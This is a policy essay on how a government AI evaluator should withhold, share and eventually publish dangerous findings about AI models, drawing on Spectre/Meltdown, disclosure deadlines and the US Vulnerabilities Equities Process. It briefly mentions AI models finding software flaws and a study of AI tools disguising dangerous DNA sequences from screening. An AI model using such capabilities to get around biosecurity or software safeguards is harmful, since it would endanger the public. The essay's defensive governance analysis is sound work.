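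Others also got little or no warning. *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018) reports on a panel discussion among free-software developers three weeks after the disclosure. The developers of the BSD operating systems had learned of the flaws around Christmas, about eleven days before the news broke, and small cloud providers had heard nothing. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018), only IBM, of the companies that answered the Senate committee's questions, said it had contacted the US government beforehand.

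The secret got out because outsiders noticed the repairs. Linux developers work in public, and they described their Meltdown patch as a fix for a lesser weakness. But the patch slowed computers down, and Linus Torvalds, who leads the project and usually blocks such changes, accepted it. Outsiders began to work out why. Information started appearing in November, and a report in *The Register* led Google to publish on 3 January, six days early.

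The early release hurt those who were least prepared. According to Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry*, FreeBSD's developers couldn't estimate when they would have patches, and the cloud company DigitalOcean told customers that the embargo had limited its understanding of the problem. Some of the fixes prepared in advance were also faulty, including an early Windows update that let any user take complete control of the computer. Manion blamed both the complexity of the flaws and the lack of time, so telling more people wouldn't have prevented every mistake.

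Manion still called the process "reasonably successful", but thought the companies had worried too much about leaks and should have told more people. CERT/CC was one of the bodies left out, so Manion was not neutral, but the free-software developers made the same complaint. Kees Cook, a Google engineer on the panel, defended the embargo itself, saying that users would have waited months for any fix if the news had broken in July.

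The companies had told several Chinese firms, including Huawei, about the flaws while the US government knew nothing. Defense One (2018) reported that witnesses at the Senate hearing thought those firms had probably informed the Chinese government. Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018) reported that Arm had told some customers within ten days of learning of the flaws, and that Senator Maggie Hassan called the delay in telling the US government "troubling". Andrew Huang, a hardware designer on the free-software panel, suspected that foreign intelligence services had been watching the companies' messages anyway. He thought the embargo mostly hid the flaws from people who could have helped to fix them.

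Companies also have reasons not to tell governments. A government can be both a customer and a regulator, and a company that tells one government may have to explain why it didn't tell another. Microsoft runs a programme that gives approved governments five days' notice of flaws. Spectre and Meltdown became public six days before the planned disclosure date, so notice under that programme would have arrived a day after the flaws were public.

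The supply chain is a good guide to who should hear about a particular flaw. In the hospital example, it leads to the maker of the booking program. It doesn't work for the finding that a model can take over small networks, because nearly everyone with a network would need to be told, so the evaluator has to warn the public. For any narrower finding, the evaluator should assume that visible repairs will reveal the secret and have a public statement ready from the first day.

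### What evaluators can borrow from AI developers

The leading developers already vet outsiders who want models with fewer safeguards, so a state evaluator wouldn't have to invent its admission checks. The table lists the main rules as they stood in autumn 2026.

| Programme | Who may apply | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity check and secure login |
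| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations that test security by attacking systems | Background checks, controlled devices, proof of past work, at most 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to attack critical systems such as power grids in tests | Joint review with the US government, at most 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | For individuals, an identity check and a physical security key |
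| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Stronger checks, and separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| OpenAI, biology research | Organisations | A purpose that fits the institution's mission, and a named person who watches for misuse by staff |

Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access everywhere until it is back within the limit. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. OpenAI doesn't let Daybreak members use it for outside customers, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee admission. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires members of the company's biology programme to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. In August Anthropic was still setting up a biology programme with the US government, according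 to *Expanding support for scientists*. By November scientists could apply through that programme for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

These checks could save an evaluator a lot of work. The plan to share the bird flu papers privately failed partly because nobody had settled who qualified or who would vet applicants. An evaluator could treat admission to one of the programmes as proof of identity and basic security, then add its own questions about how the applicant stores documents.

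The evaluator shouldn't let developers choose who sees the full results. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and OpenAI has similar powers. If researchers needed a developer's approval to see the evidence about its model, the developer could exclude its harshest critics. Applicants therefore need a way to get access through the evaluator itself.

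The developers can also enforce the terms of their programmes. They can switch off a customer's access, and they usually keep records that let them look back at any misuse. An evaluator can't take back a prompt once someone has read it. This is another reason for the evaluator to keep the material on its own machines, where it can at least record who opened which file.

A closer precedent comes from biology. Carter and Butchello report that Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science set up tiered access to data from a study published in *Science*. The study tested whether AI tools could disguise dangerous genetic sequences from the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. The arrangement shows that a leading journal will publish a paper whose riskiest data stay restricted, but it is too early to know whether the restrictions will hold. *Coding Agents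 Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, warns that coding agents could help people get around such safeguards.

### Sharing among allied evaluators

The obvious place for governments to share findings is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It took its present name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*.

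So far the network has mainly shared methods, through joint tests and published guidance. AISI reported that the network's members met in Seoul in July 2026 alongside companies and civil society groups. A meeting with those attendees is better suited to discussing statistics than attack code. Members also have national interests to protect. NIST wrote in February that CAISI would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

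Thurnherr has proposed a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to send the network. They would share low-risk material by default, including testing standards, software and definitions of an AI incident, and decide case by case on detailed test methods and on results for models already on sale. They would keep results for unreleased models out of the network, though they might share them with a particular ally. Thurnherr's main reasons are that each new recipient could leak and that the institutes could lose developers' trust.

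Sharing with one ally at a time fits what governments already do. Britain made an agreement with the United States in 2024. In May 2026, it also agreed with Australia that their institutes would exchange information on the capabilities of the most advanced models, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The Australian Government noted that its institute was still being set up, so for now Britain probably has more information to give than to receive. Agreements like these would matter more if American testers saw new models first, as the White House has reportedly asked.

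An ally's check is most useful if it is independent. Thurnherr warns that institutes that share too much may all adopt the same methods and so make the same mistakes. An evaluator that wants a second opinion should therefore send the tasks first and its own prompts later. If the ally's staff get a similar score with prompts they wrote themselves, the result is much stronger than if they had rerun the original test.

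### How the risk of a leak grows

Suppose each person who holds a secret has a chance *p* of leaking it in a year, and that each person's behaviour is independent of everyone else's. With *n* holders, the secret survives *t* years only if nobody leaks, so

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

| Holders | If each has a 1% chance of leaking in a year | If each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
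| 25 | 22.2% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 75 | 52.9% | 7.2% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 18.1% |

The rows for 25 and 75 match Anthropic's limits on users, which apply to each organisation. Ten organisations with 25 users each would make 250 holders, and if each holder had a 1 percent chance of leaking, the chance of a leak would be 92 percent. Halving the time people hold the results reduces the risk as much as halving the number of people, so 50 holders for six months are as risky as 25 for a year.

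Nobody knows the right value of *p*. Across tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had told in confidence, which suggests that 1 percent is much too high for an ordinary software flaw. But most of those flaws would have interested few outsiders. Manion thought a case as big as Spectre and Meltdown was unlikely to stay secret through a long embargo, and a finding that a model could break bank encryption would be even more tempting to leak.

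The assumption of independence is also wrong in several ways, some of which raise the estimated risk while others lower it. If 200 people read a report on one secure server and can't copy it, they share the risk of a break-in. Suppose hackers have a 5 percent chance of breaking into the server in a year, and each reader has a 0.1 percent chance of describing the contents to someone. The total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.999^200, or about 22 percent, compared with 87 percent if each reader had a copy and a 1 percent chance of leaking it. But one break-in could expose every report on the server, so the evaluator should store its most dangerous findings separately.

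Some people are also far more likely to leak than others. If 49 careful holders each have a 0.1 percent chance of leaking and one careless holder has a 20 percent chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 24 percent. Without the careless holder, it would be about 5 percent. Better vetting would reduce this group's risk more than cutting its size in half.

Holders also influence one another. A person who knows that 200 others have the same document may expect never to be caught leaking it, and once a rumour is out, journalists call everyone who might confirm it. In these cases *p* rises with *n*, so the formula makes a long list look safer than it is.

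Finally, a secret can get out without anyone leaking it. Outsiders worked out the processor flaws from the Linux patches, and vetting would not have stopped them. The formula also treats all leaks alike. A newspaper story at least alerts defenders, while a company that quietly tells its government gives that government a head start nobody else knows about.

### Insiders, markets and researchers' freedom

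Any tiered system gives some people an advantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model after the company restricted it. By June more than 200 companies and governments had access, and security firms without it had reason to fear falling behind. On the 2018 panel, Jessie Frazelle of Microsoft complained of an "exclusive club" with unclear membership rules. Jonathan Corbet, who chaired it, worried that large cloud companies would gain a commercial advantage by hearing of flaws first.

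An evaluator can reduce the unfairness by publishing its admission rules, charging nothing and giving reasons when it refuses someone. At another panel, covered by SearchSecurity, one speaker suggested including anyone who could add value, though not always giving them the full details. A small hospital with no security staff might not qualify, but it could still benefit if a regional security centre read the material and told it what to change. Anthropic allows a similar arrangement, in which an approved security firm uses a restricted model for a client who receives only the finished work.

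None of this completely removes the advantage of early access, since a warning that helps some people prepare must reach them before others. The evaluator can keep the head start short and insist that recipients use the warning only for repairs.

Early knowledge can also be worth money. Bitcoin fell sharply after the December 2026 warnings about encryption, and anyone who had known a week earlier could have sold first. A bad result for an unreleased model could affect the share price of its developer or of a company whose software the model broke into. Axios noted in June that both Anthropic and OpenAI were considering stock market listings.

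The terms of access should ban readers from trading in anything a finding is likely to affect. The evaluator should also keep a dated list of who has read what, which financial regulators could compare with trading records. A reader could still tip off a friend, but the list would make that riskier. The evaluator can publish findings that might move a company's share price after the stock market closes, but that won't help with cryptocurrencies, which people trade around the clock.

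The burden on researchers is harder to deal with. Someone who has read a secret method and later has a similar idea may be unable to prove it was their own. They may have to drop the subject or argue with lawyers about every paper. Three weeks after Spectre and Meltdown became public, some people at a free-software conference said they still weren't allowed to name the flaws.

A good contract would restrict only particular facts. Researchers should see a general description of those facts before they sign, so they can refuse if the facts are too close to their own work. They should also be able to deposit a dated copy of their unpublished ideas beforehand, as evidence of what they already knew. The restrictions should end automatically once the evaluator or somebody else publishes the facts, and researchers should be free at any time to say whether they think the official conclusion is right.

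Even with those terms, some of the best people will refuse, and an evaluator should want some of them to. If a field has only twenty experts, briefing them all would leave nobody who could discuss the subject freely. The evaluator would do better to brief four or five, so the others remain free to work on the problem, publish what they find and criticise the official account.

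## How long should a dangerous finding be withheld?

A state evaluator should withhold details only while the delay gives someone time to prepare and attackers probably haven't found the same thing. For most findings about AI models, that suggests a default of about 90 days, with extensions only for stated reasons. Security researchers have long given software makers 90 days to fix a flaw. In November 2026, Google's Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines because AI had made it more likely that several people would find the same flaw.

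### How long two secrets in cryptography lasted

In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, proposed that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, essentially the one academics later called RSA. Malcolm Williamson then found the equivalent of Diffie and Hellman's key exchange. GCHQ kept all of this secret, but Diffie and Hellman published the idea in 1976 and RSA followed in 1977. GCHQ's lead lasted about six years for the idea and four for Cocks's method.

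GCHQ waited another 20 years to reveal that it had been first, even though the secrecy had not kept the method from anyone since 1977. It put the first of six papers online in December 1997, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019) recounts that Ellis had died on 25 November and that Cocks gave a public lecture about the work on 18 December.

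GCHQ had also made little use of the idea. When Diffie visited Ellis before the announcement, Ellis told him, "you people made much more of it than we did." In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier argues that people securing a military didn't face the problems of business and private communication. The British therefore missed the idea's value for distributing keys and never thought of digital signatures.

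The American lead on the attack that the Data Encryption Standard was built to resist lasted much longer, about 16 years. But two cases are a poor guide to how long the next secret will last. If secrets end at random, one that lasts 16 years is statistically compatible with an average life from about four years to more than 600. Historians also can't study the secrets that never came out.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

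Rediscovery means that another party independently finds what someone has withheld. Two studies published in 2017 estimated how often this happens with software flaws, and their estimates were very different.

RAND, an American research institute, obtained data covering 2002 to 2016 on a private group's collection of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't know about. According to CyberScoop, outsiders had found 0.87 percent of the flaws after 90 days, 5.7 percent after a year and 40 percent after 14 years. On average, a flaw stayed out of public view for 6.9 years. These figures suggest that a government could keep a flaw to itself for a long time at little risk.

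Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead counted how often separate parties had reported the same flaw in widely used software. They found a rate of 12.7 percent overall, 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser and 21.9 percent for Android. An earlier version of the paper put Chrome's rate within 60 days at 12.57 percent. At RAND's 90-day rate, outsiders would find only about 0.6 percent in 60 days, which is about one-twentieth of that. RAND's annual headline figure of 5.7 percent makes the gap look much smaller than it is. Herr and Ablon (2017) noted in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that the choice of time interval can significantly change the result.

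Critics attacked RAND's data in particular. Flashpoint objected that nobody could check a closed dataset and that the rate looked far too low. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* called the dataset small and possibly unusual, and noted that RAND had measured how often flaws became public. RAND would have missed any flaw found by a foreign intelligence service, which would probably keep it secret. Brown of Exodus, a company that sells exploits, told Motherboard that the average shelf life was closer to one year.

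Herr and colleagues' study probably errs in the opposite direction, overstating how often others would rediscover a state evaluator's findings. Many people search Chrome and Android for flaws to earn rewards, often in the same new code, and more than 60 percent of rediscoveries in these two products came within a month of the first report. People who collect exploits have good reason to prefer flaws that others will miss, so RAND's rate is the better guide for obscure findings, and Herr and colleagues' rate is better for obvious ones.

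### Rediscovery since AI began finding flaws

Both studies predate AI models that can find flaws unaided. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) counts 89,749 newly published vulnerability records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. It also describes a flaw in PHP, a language used to build websites, that three parties reported within six weeks in October. Attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended.

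The Linux project's security team planned to keep a flaw called Dirty Frag secret until 12 May 2026, but a third party accidentally revealed it on 7 May, before all the patches were ready, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*. Torvalds complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools," Linux Pro Magazine reported. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told The Register that roughly 30 percent of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted to a mailing list for security developers, Stanley (2026) considered assuming that others could easily find any flaw found with AI, and no longer keeping such flaws secret at all.

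Direct comparisons of AI models show less overlap. The security company Echo had three leading models search the same code, and they found 121 distinct potential flaws. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three. Those counts still imply that a flaw picked at random from the models' lists had about a 30 percent chance of being on at least one other list. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares Google's AI bug finder with an older automated tool. Their overlap was 25 percent in six months of real reports, but about 60 percent in dedicated experiments.

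A test that runs each model only a few times probably understates how often people will rediscover a flaw in practice. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave cheaper models files containing flaws that an AI system had already found. Repeated scans found more of the flaws, and spreading the scans across different models found still more. Thousands of people now run such scans. Nobody seems to have published an annual rediscovery rate for the AI era that could replace RAND's, so an evaluator has to plan for a range of rates.

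### A simple model of a secret's life

If rediscovery happens at a constant rate *r*, then

chance that a secret is still exclusive after time *t* = e^(−*rt*)

The rate is easier to picture as the time it takes for the chance of rediscovery to reach 50 percent. If that is six months, *r* is about 0.116 a month, and a finding has a 71 percent chance of staying secret for 90 days.

| Rediscovery becomes an even bet after | Still exclusive after 30 days | After 90 days | After 180 days | After a year |
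|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 12 years (RAND's 5.7% a year) | 99.5% | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| Two years | 97% | 92% | 84% | 71% |
| Six months | 89% | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| Two months | 71% | 36% | 13% | 2% |

The model is optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that nobody else knows the secret on the first day.

Defenders need very different amounts of time. The Zero Day Initiative gives software makers 120 days to fix a flaw, and in most years since 2016 the median fix has taken 96 to 119 days. Under the six-month assumption, a secret has about a 66 percent chance of lasting 110 days. Chrome's developers fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026, and a secret has an 84 percent chance of lasting 45 days. Replacing an encryption method everywhere might take five years, and a secret has about a one in a thousand chance of lasting that long.

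Waiting has a cost if attackers already know. Let *H* be the daily harm that would follow if publication taught attackers the secret, and *L* the daily harm that publication would prevent if they already had it. Delay is worthwhile while

e^(−*rt*) × *H* > (1 − e^(−*rt*)) × *L*

so the evaluator should publish at

*t* = ln(1 + *H*/*L*) / *r*

If *H* and *L* are equal, this means publishing when the odds of rediscovery are even, which is after six months in the example. If the details would help defenders a lot, so that *L* is three times *H*, the wait falls to about 76 days. If *H* is three times *L*, it rises to a year. *H* also shrinks as people install fixes, so there is little reason to wait once they have finished.

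Nobody can measure *H* and *L* precisely, but the formula shows that delay helps only if someone is using the time to make repairs. Otherwise, delay only postpones the harm, and each month makes it more likely that attackers are already causing it.

### Deadlines for software flaws

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure deals with the same problem by setting a publication date in advance. For over a decade, members of Google's Project Zero had let software makers choose when to publish, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came (Project Zero, 2019, since updated). Under Project Zero's 90-day deadline, makers fixed 95.5 percent of 2,131 flaws in time. Project Zero extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, for which it allowed 216 days.

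| Policy | Normal time from report to publication | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC's long-standing policy | 45 days, whether or not a fix exists | Longer or shorter in unusual cases, such as flaws in a technical standard |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days, or 30 days after the fix if the maker met the deadline | Up to 14 more days to finish a fix. Seven days to fix a flaw already under attack |
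| Project Zero, since 13 November 2026 | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | Flaws under attack, flaws already public, requests from the maker and, rarely, hardware |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for the more severe flaws and 45 for the rest, down from 90 | Seven days for flaws under attack. Longer for critical infrastructure and technical specifications |

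Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers can now use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Project Zero therefore dropped the extra 30 days it used to give users to install a fix. It is shortening the main deadline in stages because software makers warned that a sudden change would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also feared that engineers would fix the flaws with deadlines first, even when others were more dangerous.

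Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports more rediscovery but gives no figure. The company still waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full details. It also gives makers less time to fix severe flaws, while Project Zero ignores severity because severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. The model above supports Project Zero's approach. A more severe flaw raises *H* and *L* together, which leaves the best date unchanged unless severe flaws also attract more searchers.

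Public records give less reason to hurry than either organisation does. Lbath and colleagues found that neither the time from report to fix nor the time from disclosure to attack had changed noticeably by late 2026. They could not tell whether this was because defenders were coping well or because attackers had yet to use AI on a large scale. A shorter deadline also doesn't give maintainers more engineers, and outside maintainers had fixed only 5 to 26 percent of the flaws that finders sent them in bulk.

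### Why a model's capability needs a different clock

A disclosure deadline for a software flaw pressures a company that can fix it, but no company can patch a capability that other models will soon share. The evaluator's own managers or ministers may also be the people most tempted to delay publication, so the deadline has to bind the evaluator.

Other developers will probably match a dangerous capability within months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap between open and closed models was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, then narrowed to 4 to 7. Lbath and colleagues estimate a gap of about 8 months from twelve security benchmarks. They also describe a faster case, in which Z.ai released GLM-5.3 four months after Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12 percent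 of 410 attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had held back the weights for only two weeks to strengthen its safety controls.

A rival is unlikely to match a new model in its first month but very likely to have done so after a year. The simple model assumes a constant rate of catching up, so it overestimates the chance of a match at first and underestimates it later. Defenders who hear about a capability two months after a model's release may have several months to prepare before anyone can download an equivalent. If they hear after nine months, criminals may already be using one.

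When an open-weight model matches the one the evaluator tested, warning the public becomes more urgent. Publishing the prompts that elicited the capability may also become more dangerous, because attackers could use them on a model whose safeguards they can remove. The evaluator should publish the warning immediately and reconsider when to release the prompts, rather than releasing them automatically. Others may soon find similar prompts anyway, since many people will be experimenting with the new model.

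### A default clock for a state evaluator

The withholding period should start on the day the evaluator's staff confirm a result. If it started when they finished the report, slow editing could postpone publication indefinitely. Each part of the finding needs its own publication date.

| Part | Default date |
|---|---|
| Notice that a test has taken place | Within a week, without naming an unreleased model |
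| Headline, score, and outline of the tasks and method | When the developer releases the model, or after 90 days if that is sooner |
| Exact prompts and software | After 180 days |
| Flaws in real software | The deadline given to the software's maker |
| Attack code or instructions that would work in the real world | No automatic date, but a review every year |

The early notice follows a practice that Project Zero began in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announced the product, the maker and the date its deadline would expire (Willis, 2025). Project Zero believes that news of an unspecified flaw in a complex program does little to help attackers. A state evaluator should give such notices for every test, and publish reassuring results on the same schedule as alarming ones, so that the timing doesn't reveal the result.

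The 90-day default for the headline is a defensible judgement. If a rival takes at least four months from a model's release to match it, defenders have a month or more to act on the headline before the rival catches up. The 180 days for the prompts come from the formula, assuming a 50% chance of rediscovery within six months and *H* equal to *L*. An evaluator with better evidence should change these numbers.

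Each extension should last no more than 90 days. The evaluator should publish a statement explaining what kind of harm it expects, who is using the extra time, what they still have to do and when the new period ends. If it doesn't, the material should be published on the original date. The reason should be specific, such as "A hospital supplier needs until 1 June to replace its login system", rather than just "national security".

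The fact that a finding has stayed secret so far isn't a good reason to extend the withholding period either. If the rate of rediscovery is constant, the chance that nobody else finds it in the next 90 days is 71 percent, however long it has already been secret. The evaluator also may not know if somebody has already found it. Measured from the start, the chance that nobody else has found it falls to 50 percent by the end of the first extension and 36 percent by the end of the second. Only exceptional findings should get more than one extension.

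The public can infer from an extension that a finding is serious, which is another reason to keep extensions rare. Project Zero granted them in fewer than one case in 200. A state evaluator deals with less familiar problems and will need more extensions, but if it extends most of its deadlines, developers and ministers will learn to ignore the default deadline.

### When to withhold for longer

The evaluator can justify long secrecy when attackers could use the details, defenders couldn't, and few other people are likely to find them. Working instructions for making a virus more dangerous are the clearest example. People can't be patched the way software can, and health officials can order vaccines or watch for outbreaks without the instructions. *L* in the formula is close to zero in this case, and there may be no date at which publication does more good than harm. But even a small defensive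 use limits how long secrecy is justified. If *H* is 99 times *L* and there is a 50% chance of rediscovery after six months, the evaluator should publish after about three years and four months.

Weaknesses in encryption are a harder case. Users may need years to replace the affected method, and a difficult mathematical attack may stay secret for a long time, as the one on ciphers like the Data Encryption Standard did. But Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in current encryption within months of each other, though perhaps not the same ones, so such secrets may now last much less time. The evaluator should therefore tell users early to replace the method, and withhold the details of the attack for longer.

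Even in exceptional cases, some events should end the secrecy early. If criminals start using the method, the evaluator should release, within seven days, whatever would help defenders. Security teams already use that deadline for flaws under attack. If an outsider publishes the same method, the evaluator should promptly say whether it works and how serious it is. Withholding its own account for another 20 years, as GCHQ did, would mainly deprive defenders of an expert opinion.

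## Who should decide what is withheld, and how can outsiders check?

A state evaluator is usually the best body to decide what to cut from its own reports, if it follows published rules and someone independent reads the uncut version. In the US, a board of government agencies makes similar decisions about software flaws. Its members and criteria are public, but its individual decisions are mostly secret. In November 2026 the non-profit METR published an assessment of Anthropic after the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's terms of access let it say so, so readers knew how much they were taking on trust.

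### Five possible deciders

Whoever decides what to withhold has to understand the finding and should have little to gain from hiding it. Other people also need a way to challenge the decision.

| Decider | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator itself | Knows the test best, but may know little about real attackers | May want to hide a weak test, or keep a developer's goodwill | Usually only to its own superiors |
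| An intelligence agency | Knows what foreign attackers can already do | May want to use the capability itself | Rarely to anyone outside the agency |
| The developer | Knows the model and its safeguards | Sells the model | The evaluator can bargain, but the public can't |
| A board of several agencies | Combines defensive, commercial and intelligence knowledge | Members serve the same government, and one may dominate | Possible, but usually only for member agencies |
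| An independent panel | Depends on its members and what they may read | Small if members take no money from developers | Can itself hear appeals against the others |

An intelligence agency might be the only candidate for this role that can tell whether foreign hackers already use a method, in which case withholding it protects nobody. But outsiders have good reason to doubt the NSA's claims after Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the agency promoted and is widely believed to have backdoored. An intelligence agency still needs the final say over publishing any intelligence it supplied for the design of a test. The evaluator should keep that material in a separate annex, because otherwise the agency may gain control over the whole report.

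Developers should review a draft for factual errors and trade secrets, but they shouldn't decide how dangerous a finding is, because a bad result costs them sales. They also control the evaluator's access to a model before its release, which makes even a polite request to cut something hard to refuse.

An independent panel has fewer reasons to hide findings, but it is slower, and many experts in this small field have worked for a developer. It is better suited to hearing appeals, the role the Public Cryptography Study Group proposed for a five-member committee in 1981. The United States already has an appeals panel for classified documents, made up of officials from several agencies, which has fully or partly released most of the documents it has reviewed. People probably appeal the most doubtful decisions, but the record still suggests that agencies often withhold too much at first.

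A sensible arrangement would let the evaluator decide first. The developer and the intelligence agencies would then have perhaps ten working days to request specific cuts and give reasons, and the panel would settle disputes. Most people with a reason to appeal would want more secrecy, because those who want less can't see what was withheld. The evaluator's own scientists should therefore be able to appeal when a superior shelves their work, and the panel should also review some withheld reports chosen at random.

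### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), the US government decides whether to tell a software maker about an unknown flaw or keep it for spying, police work or military operations. "Equities" means the interests at stake. The White House published the VEP's charter in November 2017, six months after the WannaCry attack used a stolen NSA hacking tool to hit about 150 countries and disrupted Britain's National Health Service.

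The Equities Review Board has ten members, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). They are the White House budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and also runs the board's secretariat. The process works roughly as follows:

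1. An agency that has found or acquired a flaw submits it, with a recommendation to disclose or restrict it.
2. Other agencies with an interest have five working days to agree or object.
3. The board ratifies an agreed recommendation or votes on a disputed one. An agency that loses can take the case to the National Security Council.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the maker within seven working days "when possible", as EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017) notes.
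5. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it must reconsider after a year, according to The Washington Times (2017).

Security Today's *Trump Administration Releases VEP Charter to Increase Transparency* (2017) lists four groups of interests that the board weighs: defence, intelligence and law enforcement operations, commerce, and relations with international partners. The charter favours disclosure unless the government has a demonstrable and overriding interest in using the flaw.

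Campaigners welcomed the charter, with reservations. In *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017), the Open Technology Institute thanked the White House for the documents but called the process highly secretive. Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation was pleased that the government had named the participating agencies and their criteria. However, Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* also reports that agencies can ask the National Security Council for exceptions. *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws* notes that the board has no private-sector members, although companies and their customers bear much of the risk.

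Confidentiality agreements can also let agencies avoid review. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting. It then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had bought the use of the tool without the technical details. The 2017 charter still lets agreements with private companies and foreign partners limit what the government discloses. A government evaluator that signs a broad confidentiality agreement with a developer could avoid review in the same way.

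Soghoian argues that the process is biased towards secrecy. Intelligence and military bodies have only a minority of the ten seats, so the membership doesn't prove this. A White House statement reproduced in Lawfare's *Document* stresses the role of agencies whose job is protection. According to Healey and Daniel's *After the Flood* (2026), the NSA's own hackers have sometimes wanted to disclose flaws they considered too dangerous to keep. But members without much technical staff may depend on the NSA to explain what a flaw could do, which would give the agency more influence than its share of the votes.

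The public can't settle the argument because it doesn't have the numbers. Threatpost reported in 2017 that the charter required an annual report on how many flaws the government had discovered, kept and disclosed. A law Congress passed later, as posted on congress.wiki, requires an annual classified report to the congressional intelligence committees, and a notice within 30 days when an intelligence agency significantly changes how it chooses flaws to submit.

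The first public figure, which appeared only in 2025, was that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten it had previously decided to keep. It didn't include the number still secret. The government would have disclosed 91 percent of the flaws it considered that year if it kept four, but only half if it kept 39. The NSA had said in 2015 that it disclosed 91 percent of the flaws it reviewed, but it didn't say how serious the others were or whether it had used the disclosed ones first.

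Healey and Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argue that the process must change to handle the large number of flaws found by AI. A board can debate a few dozen flaws a year one by one, but not thousands.

A state evaluator could use the VEP for a flaw that a model finds in real software during a test. The process doesn't fit a finding about a model's capability, because nobody can patch a capability. Some of its rules would still help with such findings, including named members, short deadlines, a presumption in favour of disclosure and a yearly review. Executive Order 14409 put the classified AI benchmark under only three agencies, and the government has published far less about how they decide than about how the VEP works.

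In Britain, GCHQ runs its own equities process for software flaws, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge with a staff of inspectors, oversees it. The commissioner can examine individual cases, which no one can do from the figures the United States publishes.

### CAISI's ties to the White House

People disagree about whether CAISI's reported new ties to a White House office will help the agency or muzzle it.

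One argument for having CAISI report to the White House is that it lacks influence now. Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but nobody in the government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to them. CAISI seems to have tested one of the restricted Anthropic models only days before the government took the model offline, with little apparent effect. If CAISI reported to the White House, people might at least listen to it, and it might get more money. Transformer puts its funding this year at about $15 million, a third of which comes from a loan.

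AISI offers some support for this argument. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became its interim director. These ties have helped AISI influence other parts of government, yet it still publishes critical reports on named models. The letter from Senator Budd's office asked for a similar combination at CAISI.

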